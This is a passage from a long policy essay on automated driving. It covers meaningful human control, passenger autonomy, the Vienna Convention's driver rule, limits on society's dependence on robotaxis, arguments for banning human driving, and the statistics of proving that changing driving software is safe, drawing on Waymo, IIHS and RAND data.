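One of the Commission's examples suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. To show that early distrust of automation is normal, the Commission noted that people once feared electronic lifts would break down and eliminate jobs, yet lifts are now among the safest means of mass transport. Because buildings with lifts also have stairs, most people can rely on a lift without being stranded when it fails, although someone in a wheelchair cannot. By analogy, a society could depend heavily on automated driving as long as people kept a usable alternative. The Commission did not state this condition, but its arguments about individuals seem to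 require it.

### Meaningful human control

A person with a stop button may still lack control, because they may not have the time or knowledge to use it well. This problem first attracted attention in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control". Many governments accepted the phrase, but few could say exactly what it required.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own.

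The first condition, tracking, is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

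The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Control fails if programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to operators who accept it but overestimate what the system can do.

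A driverless robotaxi trained on recordings from its fleet should respond to the reasons behind traffic law and the interests of other road users, though perhaps not to a passenger's wish to cut a corner. If it reliably slows down for children outside schools, but most of the children in its recordings were near a school sign, it may have learned to slow down for the sign. An examiner can check by showing it the child and the sign separately. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 failed in a comparable way, because its software did not allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating whether vision-language models, which process images and text, respond to human reasons when they make driving decisions.

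Tracing is harder because the passenger doesn't know how the software behaves, and remote support staff may first see the car when it needs help. The best candidates for responsibility are the engineers who chose the training data and the manager who released the version, provided that the company makes clear who answers for what. A frozen version helps because these people can study it before anyone rides in a car that uses it.

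Gros and colleagues doubt that people can have meaningful control over driving software based purely on deep learning, because its goals and its model of the world are not explicit. They want humans to set ethical goals during design ("before the loop") and recommend combining neural networks with explicit rules. But for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, meaningful control requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and effects, not every weight. Thorough testing might provide enough understanding even for an end-to-end model.

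A driverless car could therefore be under meaningful human control while its passenger controls nothing. Under the theory, the relevant reasons can come from designers, legislators or other people, and it does not specify whose reasons should count. The theory strongly supports demands for accountability, but the passenger's right to make the final decision needs a separate argument.

### Two kinds of personal autonomy

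The argument for limiting dependence on automated driving usually appeals to personal autonomy. The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles asked designers to protect people's ability to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, points out that these aims favour different vehicles. People who want to decide how a car overtakes or treats pedestrians need to share control with it. People who are blind, too frail or too young to drive can travel alone by car only if it is fully automated. Requiring a human driver would protect the first group's autonomy but limit the second group's.

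Passengers can keep some control over a fully automated car, such as the choice of route. A driver can ignore a navigation system's recommendation, but an automated car follows its own. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, warns that the car might take passengers past shops that pay for the exposure, or along streets where someone collects their data. Passengers could enter their preferences in advance, but preferences change with the situation. Someone may normally avoid a neighbourhood that feels unsafe, yet want the fastest route through it to a hospital. A simple way to change the route during the trip would solve much of this problem without requiring any driving skill.

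### The driver requirement in the Vienna Convention

International law once seemed to guarantee human drivers final control of their vehicles. Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. According to Sever and Contissa's *Automated driving regulations* (2024), the UN's road safety working party approved an amendment in 2014 that accepted systems a human could override or switch off. From 2016, the Convention also allowed vehicles to take over driving tasks if the technology met UN vehicle regulations, so an override became one of two ways to comply.

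Article 34 bis went further. It says the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

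The article doesn't make software a legal driver or require any country to admit driverless cars. It applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets. The UK's Department for Transport, in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), considered it only a clarification because it thought the Convention had always been flexible enough. Even before the amendment, some lawyers argued that a person outside the vehicle could count as its driver by choosing the destination and route, which is about as much control as a taxi passenger has.

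Each country can thus decide whether a human must keep final control. Sever and Contissa found that many national rules still required some driver involvement and many dealt mainly with testing. A UN body, the *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025), is working on another agreement about the use of automated vehicles in traffic.

### Limits on dependence in practice

**Voluntary use**, which the German Commission proposed in Rule 6, protects the freedom to refuse automated driving but allows crashes that automation might have prevented. Refusing is a practical option only if there are affordable alternatives, such as buses with drivers, and perhaps limits on what insurers may charge people who drive themselves. A town may have to subsidise a bus route that few people use to keep it available for those who need it.

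Manual controls let a person leave automated mode for any reason, including a dislike of the latest update. CNPEN, the French digital ethics committee, recommends that private and shared vehicles always offer both manual and automated modes. But the controls take up space, add cost and let a drunk or unpractised passenger take over, and they are useless to people who cannot drive. American regulators, by contrast, plan to drop the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. A reasonable compromise would require manual controls in cars that people own, and a stop button and a way to change the route in robotaxis.

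**Operation without a network** prevents a failed connection from disabling every vehicle at once. The BMVI Ethics Commission suggested considering vehicles that could keep their drivers safe without any outside connection. Such vehicles need more equipment on board and have less information. A connected car can learn of a traffic jam over a hill, while an unconnected one has to approach slowly enough to stop when it sees the queue. Regulators would also need to decide whether stopping safely is enough. If a thousand cars lose their connection and all stop safely, their passengers are unharmed but the streets may be blocked, so limiting society's dependence would require cars that can finish their trips without a connection.

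**Restricted operating conditions** keep automated vehicles out of traffic they can't handle and leave some roads where people still drive. Rule 5 of the BMVI Ethics Commission lists this among the ways to avoid dangerous situations, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for vehicles that cannot interact safely with cyclists. In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a level 3 system from Mercedes that worked only on mapped German motorways at up to 60 km/h. California also ties its permits to stated conditions. These limits disadvantage people elsewhere, such as villagers who have no bus and would benefit most from a robotaxi.

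**Fleet caps** limit how much of a transport system can fail together. If one version of the software carries at most a fifth of a city's passengers, a fault in it can strand at most a fifth of them. In exchange, passengers wait longer and probably pay higher fares. Few such caps exist for automated vehicles. The EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year slows growth, but it would allow all 1,500 to operate in one city. New York's 2018 freeze on most new licences for ride-hailing cars shows that a city can cap a fleet. A cap on robotaxis would have to count vehicles by software, because two brands may buy their software from the same supplier.

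**Driver training** protects the ability to take over. Under Rule 20 of the BMVI Ethics Commission, driving lessons and tests should cover the proper use of automated systems. CNPEN wants training based on research into the skills that users of these vehicles need. Neither proposal would maintain the skills of people who passed their test long ago. That would require regular practice or retesting, which takes time and means having people with rusty skills drive manually. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, but airlines can check their pilots far more easily than a state can check millions of motorists.

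**Human operators on board** have attracted the most political support, partly because they also preserve jobs. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in automated vehicles. That year the Teamsters, a union representing lorry and delivery drivers, backed AB 33, a California bill to require an operator in automated vehicles delivering goods. California's governor had vetoed similar bills for heavy lorries in 2023 and 2024.

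Minneapolis came close to requiring human drivers in robotaxis in 2026. Hughes reports in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (2026) that the city's "Workers Drive Minneapolis" proposal would have required robotaxi companies to obtain a city licence and to have a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, sit within immediate reach of the controls. Council member Robin Wonsley defended it as a protection for public safety and immigrant workers' jobs. Waymo called it "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override him on 15 October, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

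Waymo's complaint is understandable, since at $16 an hour, a monitor for a car that runs 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 a year in wages alone. The gain in safety is less certain. The Uber car that killed Herzberg had a safety driver, who was looking at a phone. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that operators will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A monitor is unlikely to keep seeing the situation that way in a car that almost never makes a mistake.

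A person on board can help in other ways, however. Abdullahi Abshair, a driver and union organiser whom Hughes quotes, has helped drunk passengers get home safely and carried groceries for elderly ones. A monitor could also move a stalled car out of a fire engine's way. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September 2026, after months of reports that driverless taxis were impeding emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Remote operators might do some of this work more cheaply. CNPEN recommends that remote operators be able to take back control of automated public transport at any time, where feasible, but they depend on a network that may have failed.

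CNPEN also proposes that local authorities consult the public before allowing automated vehicles on their streets. A town could then choose its own combination of limits before it came to depend on the vehicles.

### The person who insists on driving

The main objection to all this is that driving puts other people at risk. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 0.5 other people per million kilometres, and automated vehicles 0.1. A million people who insist on driving 10,000 km a year each would then cause 4,000 more serious injuries a year than automated vehicles would, to people who never agreed to the risk. Each driver would account for only one of these injuries every 250 years, so the risk can seem small enough to accept for the sake of freedom.

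This objection applies to some of the BMVI Ethics Commission's examples. A patient who refuses medicine mostly harms himself, whereas a tired driver may kill a cyclist. When the Commission defended programming cars to minimise the number of victims, it compared this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. A supporter of compulsory automation could make the same comparison.

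Supporters of limits can reply that most of what they want puts nobody else in danger. A passenger who takes a staffed bus, changes the route or asks a robotaxi to stop somewhere safe doesn't add to the risk the way a manual driver does. The objection applies only to manual driving, and a ban is not the only remedy. If emergency braking and other assistance halved the injuries that human drivers cause, the additional injuries in the example would fall from 4,000 to 1,500. The state could reduce them further with regular retests, lower speed limits for manual driving or a ban on it in busy city centres.

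This reply is convincing while the difference in safety is moderate or uncertain. It weakens as automated driving improves, because those 1,500 people are still injured for the sake of someone else's preference. Rule 4 of the BMVI Ethics Commission itself requires balancing personal freedom against the freedom and safety of others. At some point that balance could justify keeping manual drivers off most public roads. Even then, people would need another way to travel when the automated vehicles stopped working, and some trained drivers to provide it.

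## The case for relying on automated driving wherever it is safer

Every limit on automated driving leaves some trips to human drivers. If they crash more often than the software would have, the limit leads to deaths, including those of people who had no say in it. Philosophers, policy researchers and doctors have argued from this point. Some want only faster approval, while others would eventually ban human driving.

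### Human drivers as "drunk robots"

The best-known argument for a ban on human driving comes from the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but that their right to endanger others without consent is much weaker. Societies accept the danger from ordinary driving because they need transport, but they punish drunk drivers for adding danger that the trip doesn't require. Once driverless cars endanger others less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel also adds unnecessary danger. Sparrow and Howard conclude that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal after that.

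Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to push the law in this direction. An injured cyclist might sue a driver for taking over from a safer system, or the manufacturer for fitting manual controls at all. But they thought governments would begin with new cars, or with cars that can already drive themselves, because owners keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, turned the comparison with drunk driving into a more careful argument. If two ways of reaching the same goal are equally available and similar in cost and effectiveness, they argue, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. For cars, this gives four conditions:

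- automated vehicles are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars
- they cost about the same
- they serve people's purposes about as well and as reliably
- they put other people at less risk of death and injury

Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5% or 10% difference in risk as significant across a large population. They add that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination would also justify a ban on making and selling new manual cars. But their argument concerns level 5 vehicles, which no manufacturer offers, and robotaxis serve only some cities. By their argument, then, nobody yet has a duty to stop driving.

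The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made the weaker claim, in the first half of its Rule 6, that there may be a duty to introduce systems that prevent harm. That duty would fall on those who build and license vehicles, so one can accept it and still let people drive, as the Commission did. Under such a duty, regulators would need a good reason to delay a system that would save lives.

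### Counting the cost of waiting

The number of lives a delay costs depends on how fast automated vehicles spread and improve. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, described a way to calculate it. They worked at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Users of the model enter their own assumptions about travel growth, the safety of ordinary cars, the spread and improvement of automated vehicles, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. In simplified form, the number of lives saved in a year is

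S = K × a × g

To estimate how many lives automated vehicles would save each year, multiply the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving by the share of the total distance that automated vehicles cover, and then by the percentage by which their death rate is lower. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year. Using that figure, vehicles that are 10% safer and cover 5% of the distance would save 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 200 lives a year, while vehicles that are 90% safer and cover 80% of it would save 28,800. Early release therefore matters mainly because it brings forward the years when automated vehicles are much safer and cover much of the distance.

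RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures for the United States:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year vehicles are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they cover 80% of the distance | 2060 | 2070 |
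| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves assumed that automated vehicles improve by encountering more roads, weather and situations, so wide use makes them safer sooner. Without the wait, they become nearly perfect five years earlier, and people begin replacing their cars with them 20 years earlier.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the short term under most of them, and in the long term under all of them. In the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, they judged it implausible that vehicles would improve just as fast without wide use. Kalra thought the right threshold for putting vehicles on sale probably lay between slightly safer and nearly perfect, because a bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's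 husband ran a company developing automated vehicles and said that he had no influence on the work.

### What happened after 2017

The dates in RAND's example have passed. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, and the technology reached the public through robotaxis instead. By August 2026, Waymo had reported 200 million driverless miles, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year.

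Yet Waymo already reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. If its figures are right, a fairly small fleet, helped by extensive simulation, has improved much more than the RAND argument would suggest. That weakens the claim that cars must go into mass use before they can become much safer. But Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo had driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Fast rural roads may require much more experience. A regulator can let vehicles gain that experience by gradually widening their operating conditions, without having to choose between admitting them everywhere and waiting for perfection.

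Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that early release can endanger today's road users for the benefit of future ones. The objection is weaker if the vehicles really are 10% safer from the first day. It is much stronger while nobody can tell whether they are, and detecting a 10% difference in deaths takes an enormous amount of driving. They also cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that the public might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement. Kalra's worry about a backlash is more credible given these attitudes and Cruise's collapse after a single crash and its concealment, although public attitudes don't show which policy saves the most lives.

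### Doctors and the robotaxi record

Since late 2025, doctors have based the case for automation on robotaxi records instead of forecasts. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin called for a rapid expansion of automated vehicles. He wrote that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he said Waymo's data raised the possibility of eliminating crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

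In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), they relied on a study by Waymo employees of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The clinicians wanted states to drop unwarranted barriers. They also wanted federal rules requiring all companies to report comparable data, because only Waymo published enough. Slotkin said that neither organiser was paid for this advocacy or had a financial interest in an automated vehicle company.

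The comparison with a medical trial has a weakness. A typical large trial assigns patients to treatment at random, and an independent committee decides whether to stop early. Waymo chose where its cars would drive, and its own staff analysed the results. Its software also changed over the period studied, while a drug normally stays the same throughout a trial.

Schneier on Security also quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who makes the opposite comparison and thinks a drug trial with so many deaths would have been stopped. This is less convincing than Slotkin's version. Patients die in many trials of useful drugs, and those deaths count against a drug only if more patients die with the treatment than without it.

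### People who cannot drive

Delay also harms people who do not appear in crash statistics. The German Commission's Rule 1 names greater mobility as one of the purposes of automated driving. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* points to rural states without public transport, where someone with a medical condition may have to ask neighbours or family for every lift. A self-driving car would let that person choose when to travel.

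Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that older people, people without licences and people with disabilities could add up to 14% to the distance driven. The RAND model measures only lives, so these trips have no value in it and, if anything, the crashes they cause count against automation. But robotaxi companies tend to start in cities, where buses already run.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Total deaths can fall while some people's risk rises. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the danger to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022. If all cars were like these robotaxis, annual deaths would fall from about 40,000 to 22,500, but 15,000 more pedestrians would die, many of them too poor to ride in one.

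Some districts could also do worse than others. Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their miles in California without a passenger. If a company kept its depot in a poor district and served mainly a rich one, residents near the depot would get much of the traffic but little of the service.

The European Commission's expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. The German Commission wanted vehicles to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. Under its Rule 9, written for unavoidable crashes, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved in creating them.

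The clinicians can reply that, so far, the data they cite also show fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. There is also a reason not to apply the expert group's recommendation too rigidly. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Keeping it off the road would save the 100 pedestrians but let the 1,000 car occupants die. If road users are divided into enough categories, almost any new version would be more dangerous for at least one of them.

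A better response would be to change how the vehicle drives, for instance by slowing it down near crossings, so that passengers give up a little time to protect pedestrians. Regulators can only require this if they know who is getting hurt. ITF therefore recommends supplementing simple comparisons between humans and machines with like-for-like ones, and tracking how risk shifts between groups. That means collecting crash figures by type of victim and, ideally, by district.

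### More traffic

Cheap, comfortable robotaxis may lead people to travel more. If automated vehicles do all the driving, have a crash rate lower by a fraction g, and increase the distance driven by a fraction m, the number of crashes changes by a factor of

(1 − g) × (1 + m)

In Zipper's example, vehicles are 20% safer but people drive 30% more, so crashes rise by 4%. Crashes rise whenever the fractional increase in driving exceeds g / (1 − g), where g is the fractional reduction in crashes per mile. If vehicles are 10% safer, 11% more driving cancels the gain, so the 14% of extra travel by people who cannot drive now could be enough. If vehicles are 85% safer, people would have to drive more than six times as much. Extra traffic is therefore a serious objection to releasing vehicles that are only slightly safer, but a weak one to releasing vehicles as safe as Waymo reports its own to be.

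Koopman wants to count deaths per inhabitant instead of per mile. This would also show the harm when passengers switch to automated vehicles from trains and buses, which are safer still. A reader commented beneath Koopman's essay that new trips have value too, and that society wouldn't accept strict enforcement of a 40 mph limit on interstate highways, even though it would reduce crashes. Koopman's measure works well for a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey, but it is less suitable when a blind person travels to work alone for the first time, because it records only the added danger.

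### Speed limits, street design and public transport

Automation is only one way to reduce road deaths. Zipper's alternatives include technology that stops drivers from exceeding the speed limit, smaller cars, protected cycle lanes, roundabouts, traffic cameras and more buses and trains. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic, and neither had robotaxis. Local leaders credited measures such as lower speed limits, wider pavements and stricter enforcement. VTPI, a Canadian transport research institute, quotes a safety handbook that recommends encouraging young and older drivers to use public transport because these groups have the highest crash rates.

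These alternatives also create a problem for the moral argument. Bhargava and Berkey's principle applies to any avoidable risk, and a speed limiter costs little and leaves a car nearly as useful. Anyone who would ban human driving on this principle should therefore probably support compulsory speed limiters now. Sparrow and Howard discuss limiters, but mainly to predict that the public will resent them as a restriction, while welcoming automation as an improvement. They may well be right, but this doesn't explain why adopting automation would be a duty if fitting speed limiters is not.

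A city can both lower its speed limits and admit robotaxis. Zipper agrees, but fears that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to streets. Sparrow and Howard's programme would avoid some of this conflict. They want driverless minibuses to carry people between their homes and railway stations, possibly subsidies for shared rides, and eventually incentives against owning a private car.

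### From "safer" to "compulsory"

Even someone who gives no weight to the freedom to refuse automation should hesitate to require vehicles that are only slightly safer than average. As Sparrow and Howard note, a small share of drivers cause most road deaths, so a vehicle can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose that one driver in ten causes half of all deaths and that everyone drives the same distance. Deaths would then fall as follows:

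| Who switches to automated vehicles | Vehicles 10% safer than average | Vehicles 85% safer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 85% |
| Only the most dangerous tenth of drivers | 41% | About 49% |

If automated vehicles are 10% safer, forcing everyone to switch saves far fewer lives than switching only the dangerous drivers, because the careful majority would give up a safer way to travel. If the vehicles are much safer, forcing everyone to switch saves more lives. Sparrow and Howard expect developers to close the gap between the average and the best human driver quickly. Until then, they think governments should do what saves the most lives overall, which in the 10% case would mean starting with the dangerous drivers.

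The North Dakota article also sets a higher standard for a duty than for permission. For a duty, the technology must greatly reduce serious risks that people impose on others without placing an excessive burden on the user, and there must be no considerably better or fairer alternative. The article finds the case strongest for people whose health or drinking makes them unusually dangerous drivers.

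Lawmakers also have reason to wait until a replacement is available before banning human driving. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* notes that in 2015 the journalist Kevin Roose wanted human driving on public roads outlawed soon because he believed much safer vehicles were close to widespread use. If such a ban had taken effect in 2020, most people would have had nothing to replace their cars.

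Courts could start smaller, by allowing people convicted of drunk driving to use a car only if it drives itself. This would need less evidence than a general ban, because the software would only have to be safer than drivers who had already shown they were dangerous.

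## Can a system that keeps changing be shown to be safe?

An authority approving a self-driving car's software would have to know how safe it was. So would a parliament that banned human driving, or a court that let a convicted drunk driver travel only by self-driving car. But a developer may replace the software several times before a fleet has driven far enough to judge one version by its crashes. Those who favor auditing companies argue that a good record over many versions shows that a company's process works. Those who favor approving each version answer that the record comes mostly from software the company has already replaced.

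### The average driver and the careful driver

Rule 2 of the German Ethics Commission compares automated vehicles with human drivers as a whole. ITF calls this kind of standard a "positive risk balance", meaning that a computer driver should be at least as safe as a human one, and ideally safer. An evaluator can check this by counting crashes per mile. The standard is fairly low because the human total includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, half asleep or texting.

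UN Regulation No. 185 and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act refer instead to a competent and careful driver. An evaluator can apply that standard by asking what such a driver would have done in each situation. Regulation No. 157, an older UN rule on automated lane keeping, quantifies the answer. When another car cuts in, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 19 metres before the brakes come on. If this driver could have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too.

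Waymo's version of the careful driver is a model of someone who is unimpaired and watching the danger. In 2022, the company reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and put its software in the position of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver 62.5%. But Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers on real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The careful-driver standard is therefore mainly useful in tests before release. After release, the software's record on the road can be checked against the average-driver standard.

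A robotaxi can meet the average-driver standard and still do things that no careful driver would. Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses quite often, so a robotaxi that did it once in a million miles might compare well with them, but parents would still want it fixed. A system might also match the careful driver in every test and then crash more often than the average person because of a situation nobody thought to test.

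### How many miles are enough

Suppose deaths occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving m miles without a death is then e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that a system is no deadlier than human drivers, an evaluator needs a distance that an equally deadly system would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

m = −ln(0.05) / λ

Americans suffer about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation well known in 2016, using a slightly different death rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need about 605 days to cover that distance. Waymo, whose cars drive over 4 million miles a week, would need up to 16 months. The software would have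 to stay the same throughout, but new versions may arrive within weeks.

These figures assume that nobody dies. One death raises the distance to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to 572 million. Even then, the evaluator has shown only that the system is no worse than people. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. A system as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.7 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the example fleet 53 years, and a safer system would need longer.

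The human rate also has to measure the same thing as the fleet's. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles if you count crashes, but one per 100 miles if you count the vehicles that crashed. Companies count vehicles, while national statistics often count crashes. The average crash reported to American police involves 1.8 vehicles. If fatal crashes also involved 1.8 vehicles on average, the human rate counted by vehicle would be almost 2 per 100 million miles, and 151 million miles would be enough.

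Evaluators can get an answer much sooner by counting crashes that are more common than fatal ones. According to Waymo, human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. A difference that large shows up within a few million miles.

Comparing two good versions with each other is much harder, because both crash so rarely. Suppose a new version increased Waymo's crash rate by half, from 0.67 to about 1 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need about 43 million miles. The 3,000 cars would take 95 days to drive that far, and the company might have replaced the version by then. A company can prove fairly quickly that its fleet does better than human drivers, but it can't use crashes to prove that this week's version is as good as last month's.

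### Using old miles for a new version

A mathematical proof would avoid the need for so much driving. However, Ullrich and colleagues say that formal proofs of safety cannot be expected for AI systems this complex at present, so the evidence has to come from data. The dispute is then about how much of the data from an old version still counts for a new one. Statisticians sometimes handle this by discounting the old data:

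M = m₂ + a × m₁

Here m₁ is the distance driven by the old version, m₂ the distance driven by the new one, and M the distance the evaluator may rely on. The discount a runs from 0, if the old miles count for nothing, to 1, if they count in full. With 200 million old miles and 10 million new ones, M is 190 million if a is 0.9 but only 30 million if a is 0.1. The formula does not determine a, and manufacturers will argue for a high value.

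A high value is reasonable if the new version uses the same sensors on the same streets and chooses almost the same path in every recorded drive that engineers replay. A high value is hard to defend if engineers have retrained the main driving model. New hardware also lowers the value, as does a new type of road, because a hundred million miles on city streets provide little evidence of how a car will respond to roadworks on a freeway.

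Some evidence remains valid after any update, including how often each dangerous situation arises, and recordings of old near misses can become tests for new software. But evaluators have to measure again how likely the new version is to crash in each situation. They could discount old evidence by a different amount for each situation, for example counting evidence about left turns almost in full and evidence about cyclists very little. To do this, they would have to know which situations an update affects, and even the developers of a retrained network may not know.

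Supporters of audits argue instead that if a company's process for approving releases has produced many good versions in a row, the next one will probably be good too. Waymo says its crash record validates, after the fact, the process it uses to approve each release.

This argument is sensible, but it gives only limited assurance. After 50 harmless versions in a row, an auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the versions the process lets through are harmful. A company that releases a new version every two weeks could still release one or two harmful ones a year. The auditor would also have to be sure that someone would have noticed a harmful version among the 50.

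### What the crash records show

Waymo publishes by far the most detailed record. The study of 56.7 million miles that the doctors cited appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Besides fewer serious injuries, it found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Using the same methods as in the journal, the company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the same comparison, they had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

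Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than expected for human drivers, about 3 instead of about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers.

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, so outsiders can check it. It gets the data on human crashes from police records and raises the number of injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any driving in snow. The human figures leave out freeways.

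The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers took the reports that several companies had sent to NHTSA and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as events such as crashes off public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They were involved in 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

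The results for individual cities are less consistent:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, up to June 2026 | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to the police, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

The two columns cover different types of crash and different periods, so they need not match. Waymo also gives busy districts extra weight, which raises the human crash rate in San Francisco and may explain some of the gap there. The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage. It also ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover software that Waymo has released since.

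Insurance claims are another check because they show who had to pay. Waymo also took part in a 2024 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were nearly as large when compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment.

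There is much less evidence on other companies. In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using its supervised system drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers overall. That figure covers the software and an attentive human together, so it doesn't measure how safe the software would be alone. The comparison is also imperfect because owners choose when to switch the system on and their cars are newer than average. Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene, so its early miles don't measure the software alone either. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the driverless cars of companies other than Waymo, because those companies do not disclose how far the cars drive.

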